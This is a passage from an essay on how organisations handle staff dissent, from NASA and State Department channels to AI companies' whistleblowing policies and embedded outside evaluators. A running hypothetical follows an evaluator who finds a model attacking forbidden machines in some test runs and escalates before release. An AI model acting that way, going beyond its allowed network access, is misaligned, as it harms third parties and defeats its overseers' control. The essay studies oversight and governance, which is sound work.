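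There is no fixed deadline for an answer. NASA prefers to settle a dissent before acting, but the manager may go ahead at his own risk if he tells the level above him. Under that rule, Reinartz could not have kept the O-ring concern from Aldrich once an engineer had filed a dissent.

In June 2006 NASA's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off from part of its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He thought a delay would put more pressure on later flights, and that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. O'Connor and Scolese accepted that the crew had this refuge, and they wrote their objections on the document that certified the flight. Discovery flew in July and landed safely. The safe landing may have been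 luck, but Griffin knew what he was overruling and gave reasons that others could check.

A procedure can't help if people find it too much trouble to use. In July 2013, water filled the astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet during a spacewalk, and he could have drowned. Water had also appeared in his helmet a week earlier, and the team had blamed a leaking drink bag. NASA's investigators found that people were reluctant to open a formal anomaly report because they expected it to create a lot of work. Reporting an anomaly is different from dissenting, but an evaluator at an AI developer who has to fill in 20 pages about four odd test runs may also settle for a harmless explanation.

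### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Since 1971, the State Department has had a Dissent Channel, which any of its American employees may use to disagree with a foreign policy, though not to complain about pay or misconduct. The message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, a small group that advises the secretary of state. Under the department's manual, the staff acknowledges the message within two working days, shares it with the secretary and a few other senior officials, and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The policy stays in effect in the meantime, and the writer cannot appeal.

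On 13 July 2021, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that Afghanistan could collapse quickly once American troops left, and to urge a faster evacuation. Kabul fell on 15 August, 23 working days later, so a reply within the department's normal deadline could still have come after the city fell. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, later said that he had read the message, answered it and taken it into account. It is hard to tell how much the message changed, because the department was already planning some of what the diplomats wanted.

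The manual also forbids reprisals, but political leaders have not always kept to the spirit of that rule. In 2017 about 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. When asked about them, the White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

The diplomats and the NRC's staff both get an answer from someone senior, but on a timetable designed for policies and licences that last for years. The evaluator needs an answer before Monday, when the company will release its model.

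### What three AI companies offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all invite staff to raise concerns, but on different terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reporting policy public? | Yes, in full | In part, as of January 2026 | Google's general code of conduct is |
| Does lawful but dangerous conduct qualify? | Yes | In its dedicated channel, only if it breaks the Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff may raise anything that seems wrong, but safety of AI models has no procedure of its own |
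| Who can overrule safety staff? | Senior leadership, with the board above it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board above them | Executives and internal review councils |
| May staff talk to embedded evaluators? | Approved staff may, and others once the company is involved | Yes, outside a few secret subjects | No public terms |

Outsiders can't check whether a company follows its whistleblowing policy unless they can read it. AIWI reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full policy, and that Anthropic had shared details of its own and committed to publishing it. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy.

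#### OpenAI

The evaluator's concern would qualify under the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January. An employee or contractor needs only a good-faith belief that a model could harm customers, other people or society, and doesn't have to show that anyone broke a law or that 50 people might die. If ordinary discussion fails, the evaluator can go to the Compliance team, or write to it anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance consults subject experts. It may then conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

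Compliance's job is to find out whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. That is a good test for a case like Challenger, where the people responsible for the launch never heard the engineers' objections. The test would also help the evaluator if her manager had kept the four runs to himself. But Compliance does not judge whether the decision is good, so an executive who has read about the runs and releases the model anyway passes the test.

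The policy's main weakness is timing. An employee who reports misconduct can expect the company to acknowledge the report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to send an update within 30 days. The policy sets no deadline for answering a safety concern and does not guarantee written reasons or an appeal. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates for some staff, but a monthly update can come too late when a release is only days away.

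AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance and the separate category for safety concerns. It had earlier complained that the ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise and not a legal obligation, and that it was unclear how independent the people who handle reports are from executives. One protection has also become weaker. The version OpenAI (2024) published expressly forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter. The 2026 version contains only an assurance that the company can't get the data that would reveal who used the Integrity Line, which doesn't prevent a manager from guessing.

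The policy also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct. An evaluator who won't sign a test report for a lawful release isn't refusing misconduct, so she can't be sure the protection covers her. The policy's list of misconduct also includes using communication channels the company hasn't approved. That rule was in force months before OpenAI fired the three researchers who had used Signal, although the company said Signal was not the only reason.

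If her concern reached the Safety Advisory Group and leadership rejected the group's advice, the board could still overrule leadership. OpenAI has said since 2024 that the board's safety committee can delay a release until the company deals with a safety concern. OpenAI also says the committee approves the framework that sets the conditions for a launch. So people who don't run the launch can stop Monday's release, but an employee has no guaranteed way to reach them.

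Leadership has to put some of its reasoning in writing. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company documents why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An executive who overrules the evaluator could document the same two things about her four runs.

All of this depends on Compliance having experts to consult. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assesses catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says it still exists.

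#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for models that could do catastrophic harm. Since 2024, Anthropic has promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. Staff can report concerns about the officer's own conduct to board members.

Breaking the policy usually breaks no law, so this channel covers some lawful but dangerous conduct. If the evaluator's manager is right that the model passed every required test, the channel would not cover her concern, and she would have to raise it in ordinary discussion. This is a serious gap because evaluators are most likely to argue about the tests a policy leaves out. Under the 2024 rules, the officer also shared the final decision on whether a model met the policy's standards with the chief executive,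 so anyone who thought that decision was wrong would be reporting it to one of the two people who made it.

Google's code of conduct encourages staff to speak up about anything that doesn't seem right, offers a helpline and bars retaliation. Google DeepMind also has a Frontier Safety Framework, under which internal councils review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous capability. Neither document explains how a researcher could raise a disagreement with one of those councils, or when she would get a reply.

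An index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies on whether their non-disparagement terms leave staff free to report safety problems. According to AIWI, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got 0. A company that leaves former employees free to criticise it can still lack a good way to answer concerns from current staff.

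### Evaluators with a desk in the building

A worried employee can talk to an outside evaluator, who doesn't work for her manager. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, with company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what was removed.

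Anthropic allows its staff to share most things with METR, so if the evaluator worked at Anthropic, she could show METR her four runs on the day her manager refused her. METR could then ask the company about the runs and publish what it found, though it couldn't postpone the release.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing part of a risk report on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes. Another evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do significant other business. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic's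 money, but it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

OpenAI's four agreements, signed in November, are pilots. METR is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI has admitted this is a narrower job than METR proposed. Thezvi explains that Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people, who have the right to publicly explain the limits the company put on them.

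*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, sets out its terms in the most detail. It describes six weeks of work from early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment for the work and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

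Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including the kind that employees of both companies told reporters in November they feared most. But the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to act on the findings, will get them in full. Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions directly to that committee. OpenAI's own staff have no such right under the Raising Concerns Policy, because Compliance decides whether their concerns reach the committee. OpenAI could easily give them the same right.

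### What each side owes

If the evaluator has a duty to press her concern, leadership has a duty to take it seriously. She can't fulfill her duty by writing memos that nobody reads, and her superiors can't claim to be accountable for a decision if they have avoided learning what was wrong with it. Some organizations already practice some of what each side owes. The other obligations are inferred from the arguments and cases about harm, expertise and silence.

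| Duty | Existing practice | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Staff state the evidence and how uncertain it is | The NRC requires filers to describe both positions and the consequences of error | They give a range for any rate they measured |
| Staff say what would change their mind | NASA has the two sides write down the facts they agree on | They name the result in advance |
| Staff write the concern down and escalate after a refusal | NASA and the NRC let staff do this, and American securities lawyers must | It is a duty for evaluators too, if the result could change the decision |
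| Staff respect legitimate secrets | Employment contracts require it | They may always say that something relevant is secret |
| Leadership answers in writing, with reasons, by a deadline | The NRC gives written reasons, and the State Department sets a deadline | The deadline falls before the release, and silence counts as a refusal |
| Leadership allows an appeal | NASA and the NRC do | The people who hear it don't gain from the release |
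| Leadership records dissent | NRC objections stay with the document, and O'Connor and Scolese wrote theirs on the flight certificate | The board sees the objections too |
| Leadership bars retaliation | Company policies and several laws do | Someone independent reviews any dismissal of a person who has recently raised a concern |

#### Saying what would change her mind

The evaluator saw four attacks in sixty runs. If the runs are independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 16 per cent. She should give that range, because "four out of sixty" sounds more exact than it is.

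She then proposes to reword the exercises and run them again. Suppose the wording made no difference and the model still attacks the wrong machine once in every 15 runs. The chance of seeing no attacks at all in 20 new runs would be

(14/15)²⁰ ≈ 0.25,

so a clean set of 20 would prove little. In 60 new runs the chance would be

(14/15)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.016.

She can therefore promise to withdraw her request for a delay if 60 reworded runs produce no attack. Her manager then knows what would satisfy her, and she can't quietly ask for another test if she dislikes the result. He should make her the same kind of promise by saying how many new attacks would persuade him to wait.

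#### An appeal to people who don't gain

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can easily find three disinterested employees to sit on a panel, because an inspector in one office earns no more if a plant in another region stays open. An AI company will find this harder because its employees often own shares, so a successful launch may enrich everyone who could sit on the panel, including the evaluator.

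Under Anthropic's standards, outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A company could apply the same rule to at least one member of an appeal panel, such as an embedded assessor or an outside expert bound to secrecy. The other members could hold equity as long as their bonuses and promotions don't depend on the disputed release. The final appeal should go to a board committee whose members have no role in management.

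#### Whether the release should wait

Filing a dissent doesn't automatically halt work in any of the three government channels, for good reason. If one employee could stop a release by filing, she would have a unilateral veto, which is open to the unilateralist's curse. But if the release always goes ahead, an appeal may come too late to affect it.

A short hold with a fixed end is a possible compromise. Based on the earlier figure of $20 million for a two-week delay, a two-day hold might cost about $2.9 million. In 1,000 releases the evaluator raised 116 concerns, of which 18 were justified. A two-day hold for every concern would cost the company about $330 million, or $18 million for each justified concern.

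Those holds waste money if a serious fault would do $2 million of damage, but if it would do $1 billion, they pay for themselves as long as they lead to a repair in about one in 50 of the justified cases. So the company should offer a hold only for concerns about very serious harm, allow only one per concern, and let it expire unless the people hearing the appeal extend it.

#### Making a ban on retaliation mean something

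Every company in the comparison forbids retaliation, but these bans are hard to enforce because a manager can nearly always give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues probably can't either.

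An independent review before a dismissal would let a board member or an outside lawyer see the evidence while it still exists, and compare the case with how the company treated others who did the same thing. Employees, and perhaps a court, would then have more reason to believe the result. The company could still fire people who deserve it.

### From Wednesday to Monday

Suppose the evaluator's company has adopted all of this, and her manager refuses her two weeks on Wednesday morning.

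By the afternoon she has written him a page giving the four runs, the range of 2 to 16 per cent, the two explanations, and her offer to drop the request for a delay if 60 reworded runs show no problem. She also tells him where to find the details she left out because they would help an attacker. He has until noon on Thursday to reply.

He refuses again for the same reasons. She sends his answer and her page to the company's safety committee, adding that monitoring can catch this fault only after the model has attacked somebody. If he hadn't replied by noon, she would have sent her page anyway.

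The committee appoints three reviewers who have no part in the launch. She suggested one, and one comes from outside the company and owns no shares. On Friday they have a colleague check that the test network is closed and then run the 60 reworded exercises, during which the model attacks a forbidden machine twice.

The new instructions were clear, so bad wording can't be the whole explanation. But two attacks in 60 are too few to show whether the fault is rarer than it looked, and nobody yet knows what causes it. On Saturday two reviewers recommend releasing the model with stricter monitoring, while the third wants to wait.

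The executive responsible for the release reads the whole file that evening, including the third reviewer's dissent, and decides to go ahead. He writes that the attacks were clumsy, that customers' own defences would probably have stopped them, and that the company will cut off the model's network access if monitoring finds an attack outside testing. The evaluator thinks he is relying too heavily on that "probably", and she appeals to the board's safety committee.

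Two directors telephone her on Sunday. They ask sensible questions, agree with the executive and send her their reasons that night. If they had been unable to meet before Monday and she had made a plausible case for very serious harm, the release would have waited up to two days.

Everybody who could have stopped the release has refused to do so, and the procedure has no further steps. The model comes out on Monday. The six attacks are in the test report, her objection is in the release file, and she hasn't signed anything she doesn't believe. She doesn't have to pretend the directors persuaded her. She has no duty to keep arguing inside the company unless somebody finds the cause, monitoring catches an attack, or she learns that the executive's account to the board was wrong. If an embedded assessor asks about the model, she should describe the six runs, following whatever rules the company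 has agreed with him.

Over a few years, the company will build up a record of such disputes, including what each side predicted and what happened. It will then know how often her concerns were justified and how often the executives were right to overrule her. Until then, each side is guessing, probably in its own favour.
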